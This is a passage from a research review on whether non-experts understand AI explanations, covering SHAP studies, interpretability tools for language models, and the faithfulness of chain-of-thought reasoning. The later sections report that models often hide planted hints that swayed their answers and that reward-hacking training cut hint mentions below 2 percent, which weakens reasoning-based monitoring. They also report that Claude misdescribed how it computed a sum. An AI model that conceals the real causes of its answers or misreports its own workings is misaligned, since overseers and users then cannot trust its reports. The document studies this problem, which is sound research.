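SHAP charts seem likely to produce this illusion, because they give a number for every important feature but don't show how the features interact. Chromik and colleagues tested this with a model that used seven facts about each borrower to predict whether they would fail to repay. The model was a random forest, not a neural network. Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests with predictions. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk, blue cells marked values that lowered it, and stronger colours marked larger effects. Participants could also load more requests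 or enter an imaginary borrower and see the prediction.

The researchers supervised 40 participants by video call, and another 107 took part online without supervision. Participants rated their understanding of the model several times, from 1 to 7. A 4 meant understanding which features matter more than others, and a 7 meant also understanding the effect of each value and possible interactions. The table gives the average ratings.

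| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, mostly forward simulation. Supervised participants answered 2.85 correctly on average and online participants 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86. Both groups had learned something, but far less than their ratings suggested. Online participants spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten for supervised participants. The online participants were more confident in their answers despite scoring slightly lower.

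The supervised participants' ratings of their understanding fell when they tried to put it into words, which is the illusion in its original form. The online participants' ratings did not change significantly when they wrote an explanation or took the test, and fell only when they saw how many answers they had got wrong. That drop is good evidence that they had overestimated their understanding, but almost anyone would lower a rating after such a result. Asking users to explain a model to themselves may therefore correct their overconfidence only if they take the exercise seriously.

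It is less certain that the SHAP explanations caused the overconfidence. The online participants rated themselves 4.33 after seeing only predictions, and the explanations added only 0.42. Everyone had seen explanations before taking the test, so people might have overestimated themselves just as much with a plain table. About a quarter of the online participants also claimed some practical knowledge of AI, so not all of them were non-experts.

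#### Experts' ratings can mislead too

The illusion affects almost everyone, unlike the better-known tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate their performance. Domain experts may show a similar gap between how well they think they understand an AI and how well they perform with it. In the study by Schmitt and colleagues, journalists rated the AI as more understandable overall when it came with explanations and found the explanations useful, but their accuracy did not improve.

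As in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people's own ratings were a poor substitute for a test. The same caution applies to the survey in the medical imaging review, in which 97 clinicians rated GradCAM's maps highly for understandability and trust but were not tested on what they could do with them.

### Which questions people want answered

People's comments while they explore a system, or their reasons for preferring one explanation to another, are better evidence of what they want to know than test results are, because the researcher chooses the test questions.

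Six of the supervised participants in Chromik and colleagues' study thought aloud while they worked. They began by looking for rules that always hold. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of anything else, then found a borrower who didn't fit. Most then concentrated on exceptions. They copied an unusual case, changed one value at a time, and compared pairs of borrowers to see what made the difference.

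They found it hard to tell which exceptions mattered. Some wanted the program to group similar borrowers or to show examples of features interacting. Others rejected what they saw when it conflicted with their expectations. One did not notice that other features had contributed and concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, which made no sense to him. These people wanted to know how the model behaves in general and when it makes exceptions, but each explanation described only one borrower.

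In written comments collected by Ehsan and colleagues, the AI students wanted information that would help them repair the robot, while the online workers wanted confirmation that it was working properly. Many of the workers therefore valued commentary that only stated the robot's next move, because they could see that the robot then made that move. Abarca and colleagues similarly report that novices emphasised transparency and reassurance, while experts wanted more detail.

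Someone who depends on a system she can't repair can reasonably want reassurance. But wanting it also makes her easy to mislead, because a system can accurately describe what it is doing and still make bad choices. A record of how often the system has failed in similar cases would help her more than a commentary on the current one.

Heatmaps, bar charts and coloured spreadsheets are of little use to people who cannot see them, yet only one of the 79 studies reviewed by Peixoto and colleagues reported including participants with impaired vision. The researchers then developed an explanation system for a traffic manager with sight loss, with advice from people who have lost their sight. Their early results suggest that, without vision, simple explanations are easier to follow than detailed ones, and that people need a choice of formats.

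### Whether experts understand more

Most of these studies measured outcomes such as success at a task, willingness to accept an AI's answer, or opinions about an explanation. None gave experts and non-experts the same test of how well they could predict a real neural network's outputs, so the studies are weak evidence on whether experts understand such networks better.

The domain experts' clearest advantage was that they could judge the case without the AI. The journalists were already better than the online workers before they saw the AI's rating. In the digit experiment, people became much worse at catching errors when they could not read the script, even though the people, the type of network and the kind of explanation stayed the same. They understood neural networks as well as before, but they no longer had an independent answer to compare with the network's.

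Catching errors can be counted as a kind of understanding, and it is one of the five abilities that matter most for non-experts. By this measure, domain experts understand more. But they can catch errors only where they know the right answer. This ability does little to help them predict how the system will treat an unfamiliar case, or discover that it relies on a feature such as a patient's ID number.

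Machine-learning experts know to check different things than non-experts do, such as the baseline behind a SHAP chart. This knowledge helps only if they act on it, and the professionals in Kaur and colleagues' study often did not. Even specialist researchers cannot follow everything in a large network.

On this evidence, experts seem to differ from non-experts more in what they can check than in how well they understand the model. Non-experts sometimes have the advantage, as when only the loan applicant could spot the closed credit card in her file.

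An experiment could separate the effects of domain knowledge and machine-learning knowledge by recruiting people who have both, only one, or neither. Each group would predict the network's outputs on new cases and try to identify its mistakes, both with and without explanations. If domain knowledge helped people only to identify mistakes and machine-learning knowledge helped them only to predict outputs, that would support the view that the two kinds of expert have different strengths. If neither kind of knowledge improved prediction, training non-experts in machine learning would probably not make explanations much more useful to them.

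## Experiments that show non-experts the inside of a language model

Most experiments with non-experts have used post-hoc explanations. When Sixt and colleagues tried explanations drawn from a network's activations, people learned less from them than from a plain grid of images. A few teams have since shown people without training the inside of a language model. Their results are hard to compare, because there are three different things a person could learn from looking inside:

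- how such networks are built, for example that they write one token at a time
- how one prediction arose, for example why a model completed "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome"
- how the model will behave elsewhere, for example whether it will also name the right city for a little-known church

A person can learn how a language model works, why it gave a particular answer, or what it will do next without learning the other two. Similarly, someone can know how a car engine works without knowing why hers stalled this morning or whether it will start tomorrow.

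### Learning how the network is built

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a free web page of the same name that runs GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 model, in the user's browser. Users type text and follow its tokens from left to right through a diagram of the network. They can open each part to see its arithmetic, and a card in the corner guides them through 20 steps.

She can also change how the model picks its next token. One slider sets the temperature T, which divides the scores before the model turns them into probabilities:

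probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose the only candidates are "Paris", with a score of 2, and "Rome", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "Paris" has a probability of 73 percent. That probability rises to 88 percent at 0.5 and falls to 62 percent at 2. The researchers wanted users to see that temperature only changes how random the choice of words is, although people often call it a creativity control.

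More than 490,000 people have used the page. In an experiment published in 2026, Cho and colleagues compared it with a popular blog post and a popular video on the same subject. The 90 participants said they knew little about generative AI but wanted to learn how it works. Each studied one of the three resources for up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz with seven multiple-choice questions. People who had used the page answered 73.3 percent correctly, or about five of the seven. The other two groups did worse (p = 0.021 for each comparison).

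The video group scored lower on the quiz than the tool's users but rated their own understanding about as highly. One viewer who had rated their understanding 4 out of 5 admitted to not remembering the details once the quiz began. The video's smooth narrative may have made the material feel familiar without helping viewers remember it.

The tool's advantage is less certain than the p-values suggest. The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, almost a third, and Haag's meta-analysis counted excluding even a tenth as a possible source of bias. Some were excluded for failing simple questions about the resource they had studied. Those questions differed between the groups, so they may have filtered out inattentive people more strictly in one group than in another. The researchers also tested only for an advantage of the tool, which makes a significant result easier to reach.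 Finally, 30 percent of the participants had a background in computer science or information technology, so the sample was not typical of the public.

The quiz tested only how transformers are built and how they generate text. One question was why a transformer uses several attention heads. Users could watch probabilities change for a sentence of their own, but nobody tested whether they could explain one of those changes or predict the next. After using the sliders, one participant still wrote about "how much creativity I want it to have".

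GPT-2 shares its basic structure with much larger models, but it is a poor guide to how a 2026 chatbot behaves. Lessons about how the network is built should therefore apply to current systems better than lessons about what it tends to say.

### Finding something interesting in one prompt

Lincroft and colleagues wanted non-experts to be able to trace a prediction as well as see the network's structure. Before designing PatchLens, they held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used a code notebook to run the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, and then explored their own questions.

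Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student, who was looking for gender stereotypes, wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Another student entered the opening of "Roses are red" and found fragments in the intermediate layers that nearly rhymed, before the final rhyme appeared.

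The student with the pilot prompt did not know how to draw firm conclusions about general trends from it. Her caution was justified, because "steward" could reflect a stereotype about women on aircraft, or the model might just associate pilots with cabin crew. To tell which, she would have to try many other occupations and compare them with prompts that did not ask for a female counterpart. Another student generated many variants but ended up with more graphs than they could read.

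Several students also noticed that the logit lens only reads the model's activations, and asked for a way to intervene.

The workshop also reduced some students' confidence. One with a background in computer science said, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work." Those who lost confidence had been the most confident at the start, and Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as students correcting an inflated view of their knowledge. That is plausible, because the same students were making competent observations. But some also said that they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the instructors, not because of its output, and someone working alone would not have that help.

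### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

PatchLens requires no code. A user types a prompt and sees its logit-lens grid. Clicking a cell lists its ten highest-ranked tokens and highlights the earlier cells that could have influenced it. To patch an activation, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid to the same layer of another prompt's grid. A third grid then shows the patched run. The models run on remote computers, so users can examine models far too large to run in a browser.

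A nine-unit tutorial supplies 18 prompts that the researchers checked in advance, so that a beginner's first experiments give clear results. Clear results matter because a beginner may think the tool is broken when a patch changes nothing, though a researcher can learn from that result. One participant in the later trial spent a long time on patching and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work."

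The 2026 trial included 61 people with no formal background in AI, although 52 of them used generative AI at least several times a week. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned them to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. Afterwards everyone answered the same 13 multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32 | 29 |
| Mean correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
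| Mean self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |
| Extended one of the tool's examples | 18 people | 14 people |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 9% | 45% |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 34% | 10% |

#### The knowledge scores

Transformer Explainer's users scored 1.22 questions higher on average than PatchLens's users, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.34 lower to 2.78 higher. The tools may be equally good, or Transformer Explainer may be clearly better. The result rules out only a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question. The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 2.2 questions.

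Lincroft and colleagues argue that the inconclusive result is partly due to what their test measured. In one question, all four answers referred to the model's weights, a word that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial, so a PatchLens user could have understood the idea without recognising it in the answers. The objection is fair, but that question accounts for only a quarter of the gap. Without it, Transformer Explainer's users were still 0.91 questions ahead out of 12, and that difference was also inconclusive.

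Other features of the trial could have widened or narrowed the gap. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in learning about AI from the start. The researchers also excluded six people, four of whom had resubmitted the entry form with different answers about their AI background until they were admitted. With all six included, the gap shrank to 0.54 questions. Nobody took the test before using a tool, and there was no group without a tool, so the scores do not show how much either group learned.

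A more serious problem is that the test left out most of what distinguishes PatchLens. The questions covered how chatbots generate text, why their input length is limited, and how a "memory" feature gets old messages to the model. No question presented a grid and asked what a patch had shown, and none asked participants to predict the output for a new prompt. The trial therefore compared the two tools on general knowledge of how language models work, which is closer to what Transformer Explainer teaches.

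Such knowledge can still support some predictions. Someone who knows that a chatbot without a memory feature receives only the current conversation can predict that it will not have access to what she typed in an earlier one. But this prediction follows from how the whole system is set up, which she could learn from one sentence without examining any activations.

The study used only self-ratings to measure how well people could explain a single prediction. Before and after using their tool, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they could explain why a model had given one answer and not another. More people raised their rating after using PatchLens than after using Transformer Explainer, but the comparison between the groups was inconclusive. Even a clear increase would have shown only that participants thought they understood more. On the tested topics, PatchLens users rated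 themselves about as highly as Transformer Explainer users did, but they answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 percent for the other group.

#### Writing their own prompts

The clearest difference was in how people used the tools. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Many of the PatchLens prompts kept the form of a tutorial question but changed its content. After an exercise showing that the model has access only to what is in the prompt, one person tried "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Another adapted an exercise on false arithmetic to write "Cats are made up of small mice", followed by an unfinished sentence about dogs.

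Part of the difference comes from the tools' design. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each tutorial unit includes a suggestion to try one of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and 9 of its 29 users never ran another. The result suggests that people explore more when they have learned from a tool what kind of question to ask. Both tools let users type anything, so that freedom was not enough by itself. Because the designs differ, the result does not show that seeing activations makes people more curious.

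In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, 26 of the 30 people who used Transformer Explainer named interactivity as one of its most helpful features, and many singled out the option to enter their own text. In the later trial, the prompt log showed that almost nobody typed a completely new prompt. People can praise a feature in a survey without using it much, although the two studies had different participants and tutorials.

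PatchLens's users also reported less mental demand, the only one of four ratings of their experience that clearly differed between the groups. Transformer Explainer's users more often wrote about unfamiliar terms, while PatchLens's users more often wrote about operating the interface. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the difficulty had moved from the material to the interface. But 38 percent of PatchLens's users also had trouble understanding what the rows, layers or cells meant, compared with 24 percent of Transformer Explainer's users who had trouble understanding its display. This difficulty concerns the material as much as the interface, because someone who can't tell what a cell represents can't interpret the result of moving it. These percentages come from short written comments, and the two researchers who sorted them often disagreed before settling on a shared classification.

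### A second model as narrator

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that analyses OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. ELIA uses a second model to describe in words what users see, whereas PatchLens leaves users to interpret it themselves. One page shows a heatmap of feature attributions and another shows a circuit graph. A third compares OLMo-2's activation for the user's prompt with average activations for kinds of task, such as translation or naming capitals.

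On each page, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model that can process both images and text, receives a picture of the analysis and a summary of its main data, then writes a few paragraphs of explanation. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the reader might learn that features for "country-related terms" were active in layer 10 and features for geographical knowledge near the end.

ELIA checks the text in three steps:

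1. Qwen lists the factual claims in its own explanation.
2. A program compares claims about numbers, layers and features with the data from the analysis.
3. For more abstract claims, such as "early layers handle syntax", Qwen judges whether they fit the data.

The user then sees each claim marked as verified or contradicted. Across all the analyses Eidt and Feldhus report, 628 of 667 claims (94 percent) passed. The lowest share was 87 percent, for one type of heatmap.

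This procedure can catch a narrator that misreports a number or names the wrong layer, errors a non-expert would rarely notice. But in the paper's examples, it also passed claims without establishing that the stated reasons were true of OLMo-2. One claim about the heatmap was that the word "The" mattered because it set a formal tone. The checker confirmed only that the word's score was above a threshold, which is no evidence about tone. Another claim was that high activations suggested strong confidence in the output. Qwen approved it on the general principle that late layers combine information into a final answer.

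For circuit graphs, the check is also partly circular because Qwen itself generated the features' labels, using the tokens that activated each feature most. When ELIA verifies that "country-related terms" appears in layer 10, it confirms only that the explanation repeats Qwen's label correctly, without testing whether the label is right. Eidt and Feldhus recognise the risk of using one model both to write explanations and to check them. They limit it with fixed rules and with settings that make Qwen's answers repeatable, though repeatable answers can still be wrong.

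There is better evidence that the circuits themselves matter. When the researchers removed the features and paths that ELIA identified, OLMo-2's output changed much more than when they removed random ones. This supports the choice of features, though it doesn't test the sentences describing them.

#### Why near-perfect scores prove little

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 undergraduates in computer science, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. After each analysis page, the students answered three multiple-choice questions about it, nine in all. The average score was 0.95 for novices, 0.98 for intermediates and 1.00 for experts. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The researchers conclude that ELIA helped reduce the knowledge gap between non-experts and more experienced users.

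To show that ELIA's explanations closed the gap, the researchers would need to know how large it was without them. They report no test beforehand and no group that saw the same graphs without the text, so they can't rule out that there was no gap and novices would have scored 0.95 anyway.

The questions also seem to have been too easy to reveal a difference between experts and novices. The novices averaged 0.95, so two novices together made about one mistake in 18 answers. Suppose experts could answer 90 of 100 hard questions about circuit graphs and novices only 50. Both groups would still get nearly full marks on a quiz of questions they all found easy. The experts in this study got full marks, so the quiz could not have shown how much more they knew than the novices.

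More experienced groups scored higher, as expected, but the correlation of 0.30 between experience and comprehension was not significant. With 18 people, it would have had to reach about 0.47 to be significant, and the measured value is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The study could easily have missed a substantial link, so the non-significant result is not evidence that the groups understood equally well.

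A better test with these participants still wouldn't show what a nurse or a loan officer could learn, because computer science students are used to graphs and technical language. The main circuit graph overwhelmed some of the students, who also found the heatmap confusing and frequently relied on the person running the session for context. That help may explain some of the correct answers.

ELIA comes closest to teaching how a model made one prediction, because its heatmap and circuit graph describe a single prompt. The high scores suggest that students could answer simple questions about such an analysis when help was available. They don't show that the students could recognise a wrong explanation or predict how OLMo-2 would respond to another prompt.

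### From one case to the next

A correct explanation of one prediction may not apply to the next, and experts have this problem too. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they repaired errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One error came from words written across a picture. The other was a gender bias, in which replacing a man in the picture with a woman shifted the model's answer towards a lower-status profession.

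The experts could turn features from a sparse autoencoder up or down and watch the answer change. All eight corrected both kinds of error, though some had not identified the cause or the feature responsible. So people can directly control one prediction without understanding how it arose. The experts warned that suppressing a feature could disturb other predictions, and that a correction for one image might not work for the next. A beginner might miss this limit, which also applies to PatchLens. The tool patches one place in one pair of prompts, and its output does not show how far the result extends.

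*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what people expect of AI systems in new situations, although its tutorials did not show activations. The study assigned 605 US adults to one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, or how datasets represent the world. For each topic, one group used an interactive tutorial, another read a static version, and a third received no tutorial. The interactive tutorial on language models let people hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model would put there, and watch the list change as they edited the rest of the sentence.

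At the start and end of the experiment, participants read about a realistic use of AI, identified what could go wrong and chose sensible safeguards. Scores on the language-model topic fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because their behaviour is probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues propose that the way the tutorial represented the model may be the cause. Neither account explains why people without a tutorial also did worse, since they had been shown nothing that could confuse them.

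A simpler explanation is that the questions changed. On the language-model topic, the first set was about a system for summarising scientific papers that a company withdrew after three days, and the second was about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a legal brief. If the second set was harder, scores would fall regardless of what people had learned. On the fairness topic, people without a tutorial improved from 0.25 to 0.69 at identifying the problem, which shows how large such an effect could be.

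The rise in other groups' scores is therefore also weak evidence of learning. After adjusting for earlier scores, the researchers found that the interactive tutorials did not do significantly better than static text or no tutorial. On questions about the other topics, people who had used an interactive tutorial outperformed those who had no tutorial, but not those who had read the static version. This suggests that some instruction may help people recognise risks in unfamiliar situations, but it does not show that the interaction is what helps.

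The questions were also about AI systems in general. Someone who had read news reports about lawyers citing invented cases could answer the question about the legal brief without knowing how a language model works. Participants in this study and in the trials of PatchLens, ELIA and Transformer Explainer did not have to predict how a particular model would answer a new prompt.

It is also uncertain whether knowing how a model works changes how people use it. Lincroft and colleagues cite two studies with different results. In a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails led people to ignore more of its correct recommendations, but not to accept fewer of its wrong ones. In a 2026 study by Clerc and colleagues, students who attended a two-hour workshop became better at rewording their requests and judging the answers. The PatchLens trial ended before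 its users returned to an ordinary chatbot, so it could not show which of these effects they would experience.

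## Explanations written by language models

People using an ordinary chatbot can ask why it gave an answer and get a few sentences of explanation, rather than activations or circuit graphs. They can read the explanation without a tutorial. However, the same network generates it, and it may not match how the network computed the answer.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can change the answer. A justification written after the answer can't affect it. That justification may be accurate, or it may only describe how a person would have reached the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, instead of the two paths in their attribution graph.

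Language models can also put another method's output into words, such as the Shapley values for a loan decision. The language model is then usually describing a model other than itself.

### Planting a hint

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers can plant a clue and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
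2. It answers the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the model switches to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. A second model checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If the model switches its answer from B to C on a chemistry question, but its reasoning discusses only chemistry, a reader gets a false account of why it chose C.

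In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind and found faithfulness rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 models with public parameters, the newest from early 2026, and found an average rate of 69.7 percent over 10,276 switched answers. The table shows five of these models. The first column gives the faithfulness rate as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, and the other two columns come from a rougher search for keywords such as "professor".

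| Model | Faithfulness rate | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 69.7% | 87.5% | 28.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39 percent in the 2025 study to 74.8 percent in the 2026 one, so the higher rates are not evidence that reasoning became more faithful between those years. Young's study used more explicit hints, which may have made the model more likely to mention them, and its judge may have been more lenient.

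The rate at which models acknowledge hints also depends on what counts as acknowledgment. For hints about a professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, but 97.3 percent when any mention of it counted. Suppose a model writes that the professor favors C, says it will check, and then makes a faulty calculation that gives C. A reader would think the calculation produced the answer, so the stricter criterion seems better, although nobody checked Claude's judgments by hand.

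The lowest rate, 35.5 percent, was for hints claiming that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. The rate was 79.4 percent for hints that supplied a stolen answer key, but chatbot users are less likely to supply one than to mention an earlier conversation.

People who read only the final answer would usually see no sign of the hint. Young interprets this as models suppressing what their reasoning contains. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, which left little room for reasons.

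Reasoning that mentions no hint is therefore limited reassurance that no hint swayed the answer. Suppose hints sway 30 of 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 70 percent of those 30 cases. That leaves 79 answers whose reasoning mentions no hint, 9 of which were swayed by one. For a reader who sees no mention of a hint, the risk that the answer was swayed falls from 30 to about 11 percent, but she can't tell which 9 answers were affected.

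Developers find even imperfect reasoning useful for catching misbehaviour. In the title of a 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations call this "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, similarly argue that the text can help people monitor a model even if it does not exactly mirror the model's computation. But in the Anthropic study, when training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time. Developers who read thousands of these texts can benefit if the reasoning often reveals misbehaviour, but a chatbot user usually has only one text and no second run without the hint to compare it with.

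### How people read the reasoning

Even when the reasoning does affect what the model writes, readers may misjudge how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They deleted one sentence at a time from solutions to school maths problems by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. Then 80 people with university degrees read the original reasoning and picked which of four earlier sentences the later one depended on.

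In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the more obvious earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. Deleting the sentence with the length had made no difference, probably because the problem still contained the figure.

People chose correctly 29 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent, and nobody got more than 48 percent. Neither a scientific or technical background nor familiarity with this kind of text made a difference. People's accuracy was 37.8 percent on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent on text from Qwen3-32B. The second score is below chance, which suggests that people shared a wrong idea of how the text worked.

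Levy and colleagues conclude that people should not take reasoning text at face value. Their test supports this for the links between sentences, but it is weaker evidence about the final answer. Without "let me break this down", the model would have continued with different words and quite possibly still reached 540 metres. A reader who misjudges what triggered a sentence could therefore still correctly identify the facts the solution needed.

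### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation that doesn't describe what caused a model's answer could still help people predict its other answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions. In one example, a model says that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The reader predicts what the model would say if the Oscars were modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins, once from the original answer alone and once with the model's explanation as well. The explanation mentions the Oscars' shape and weight, but also their purpose and the damage they would suffer. The modification removes the first two objections, so the model might say yes, but it could still say no because of the other two.

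The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, all released before 2025. The models wrote some as reasoning before the answer and others as justifications after it.

#### Model judges

When GPT-3.5-turbo made the predictions, reasoning raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points and justifications by about 32. With the stronger GPT-4.1, the gains were about 15 and 16 points. So justifications were at least as useful as reasoning, although they could not have influenced the answer.

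These gains are partly a result of the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as wrong, so

accuracy = share of questions attempted × accuracy on those questions

On one set of altered questions, GPT-4.1 attempted 74.5 percent without explanations and 91.0 percent when given GPT-4's justifications. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 83.5 to 88.6 percent, but its overall accuracy, which counts declined questions as wrong, rose from 62 to 81 percent. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, it would have scored about 75 percent without the justifications and 85 percent with them, a gain of about 10 points instead of 19.

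#### Human participants

The 28 human participants were students, most of whom used language models often but knew little about explainable AI. They saw only GPT-4's explanations and had to guess every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve predictions for both models and people, but their evidence for people is weak. The study had 100 questions of each of seven types, so a gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Everyone also made predictions without explanations first, so practice may have contributed to the increases in both accuracy and confidence, but confidence grew far more.

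The effect depended on how the researchers altered the question. Accuracy rose from 76 to 82 percent when they added background facts. When they reversed an assumption, as with the modified Oscars, it rose only from 36 to 40 percent, which is still worse than guessing. People did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred how the model would answer about police officers.

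Model judges are also a poor substitute for human participants. On the questions that both answered, the judge's predictions matched the participants' only about 60 percent of the time.

#### Which behaviour the text explains

Other 2026 studies with model judges disagree about how much these explanations reveal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they helped predict the behaviour of every model it evaluated, and concluded that a model's own explanations contain information an outside observer could not get. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations did not help judges predict the behaviour of two Qwen models, even with Claude Opus 4.8 among the five judges. When the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped weak judges but made strong ones less accurate.

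The results may differ because the studies used different tasks. The positive study used classification decisions about data in tables, such as records of heart patients, while the other used mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. If so, the explanations are least informative when a chatbot has just done something strange, which is when users are most likely to ask for one.

### Reasoning that carries over to other models

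In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. They removed any statement of the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to five models, including GPT-OSS-20B and QwQ-32B. On medical calculations, agreement between pairs of models rose from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent. The models' average accuracy with shared reasoning never exceeded 40 percent, so at 66 percent agreement, pairs must have agreed on a wrong answer at least 26 percent of the time.

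The researchers then asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate reasoning from four sources: two single models and two combinations of models. Reasoning that produced more agreement between models tended to get better ratings, but ratings were less closely linked to accuracy. For example, participants found DAPO-Qwen-32B's reasoning clearer than GPT-OSS-20B's, although the five models were about equally accurate with either (38 and 39 percent).

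The pattern could be a coincidence, since there are only four sources. The participants were also not laypeople, and Pal and colleagues had them rate the text instead of using it because many lacked the medical knowledge for the task. Still, the ratings give no reason to think that people can recognise correct reasoning by how clear it seems. Even if reasoning leads several readers to the same conclusion, it may have played little part in how the model that wrote it reached that conclusion.

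### Putting Shapley values into words

A language model that describes a SHAP chart can at least use the chart's numbers. For *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) wrote a program that sends the chart, its values and a description of each feature to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes an explanation for a chosen audience in a chosen language. They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. The model was a combination of decision trees rather than a neural network.

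Five laypeople and two doctors rated three versions from 1 to 5 for how much they agreed with statements such as that the explanation was clear.

| | Chart only | Chart and generic text | Chart and tailored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

Dwiyanti and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and seven people can show very little. The doctors' preference for tailored over generic text amounts to a net change of three points across ten ratings. Even if all five laypeople had preferred the tailored text, five coin tosses would produce the same result once in 32 tries. The laypeople's final average is barely above the middle of the scale. The ratings measure only perceived understanding, since nobody had to predict the model's output or say what the chart left out.

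Such ratings would not reveal a problem in their example text. The text says that a high level of one liver enzyme pushed the prediction towards disease, which the chart supports, but it adds that the level may be due to alcohol use, although the model had no information about alcohol. A doctor would probably recognise this remark as general medical knowledge, but a patient could easily think the system had detected her drinking. In earlier trials, ChatGPT also sometimes confused the average prediction with the patient's own, so the program now includes definitions of both.

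An accurate written explanation of a SHAP chart has the same limits as the chart. The two imaginary loan models that produced identical SHAP charts would also produce identical paragraphs, because the text cannot recover an interaction that is missing from the SHAP values.

### Whether plain language is enough

Laypeople have trouble with charts, and text can help. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts want from explanations under EU data protection law. Participants found SHAP plots confusing, and one reported understanding written text better. In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025), more than 100 people compared a SHAP plot for a battery model with a chatbot's description of the same values. They preferred the description, regardless of their experience with machine learning. However, everyone saw the plot first, so they already knew something about the prediction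 when they read the description.

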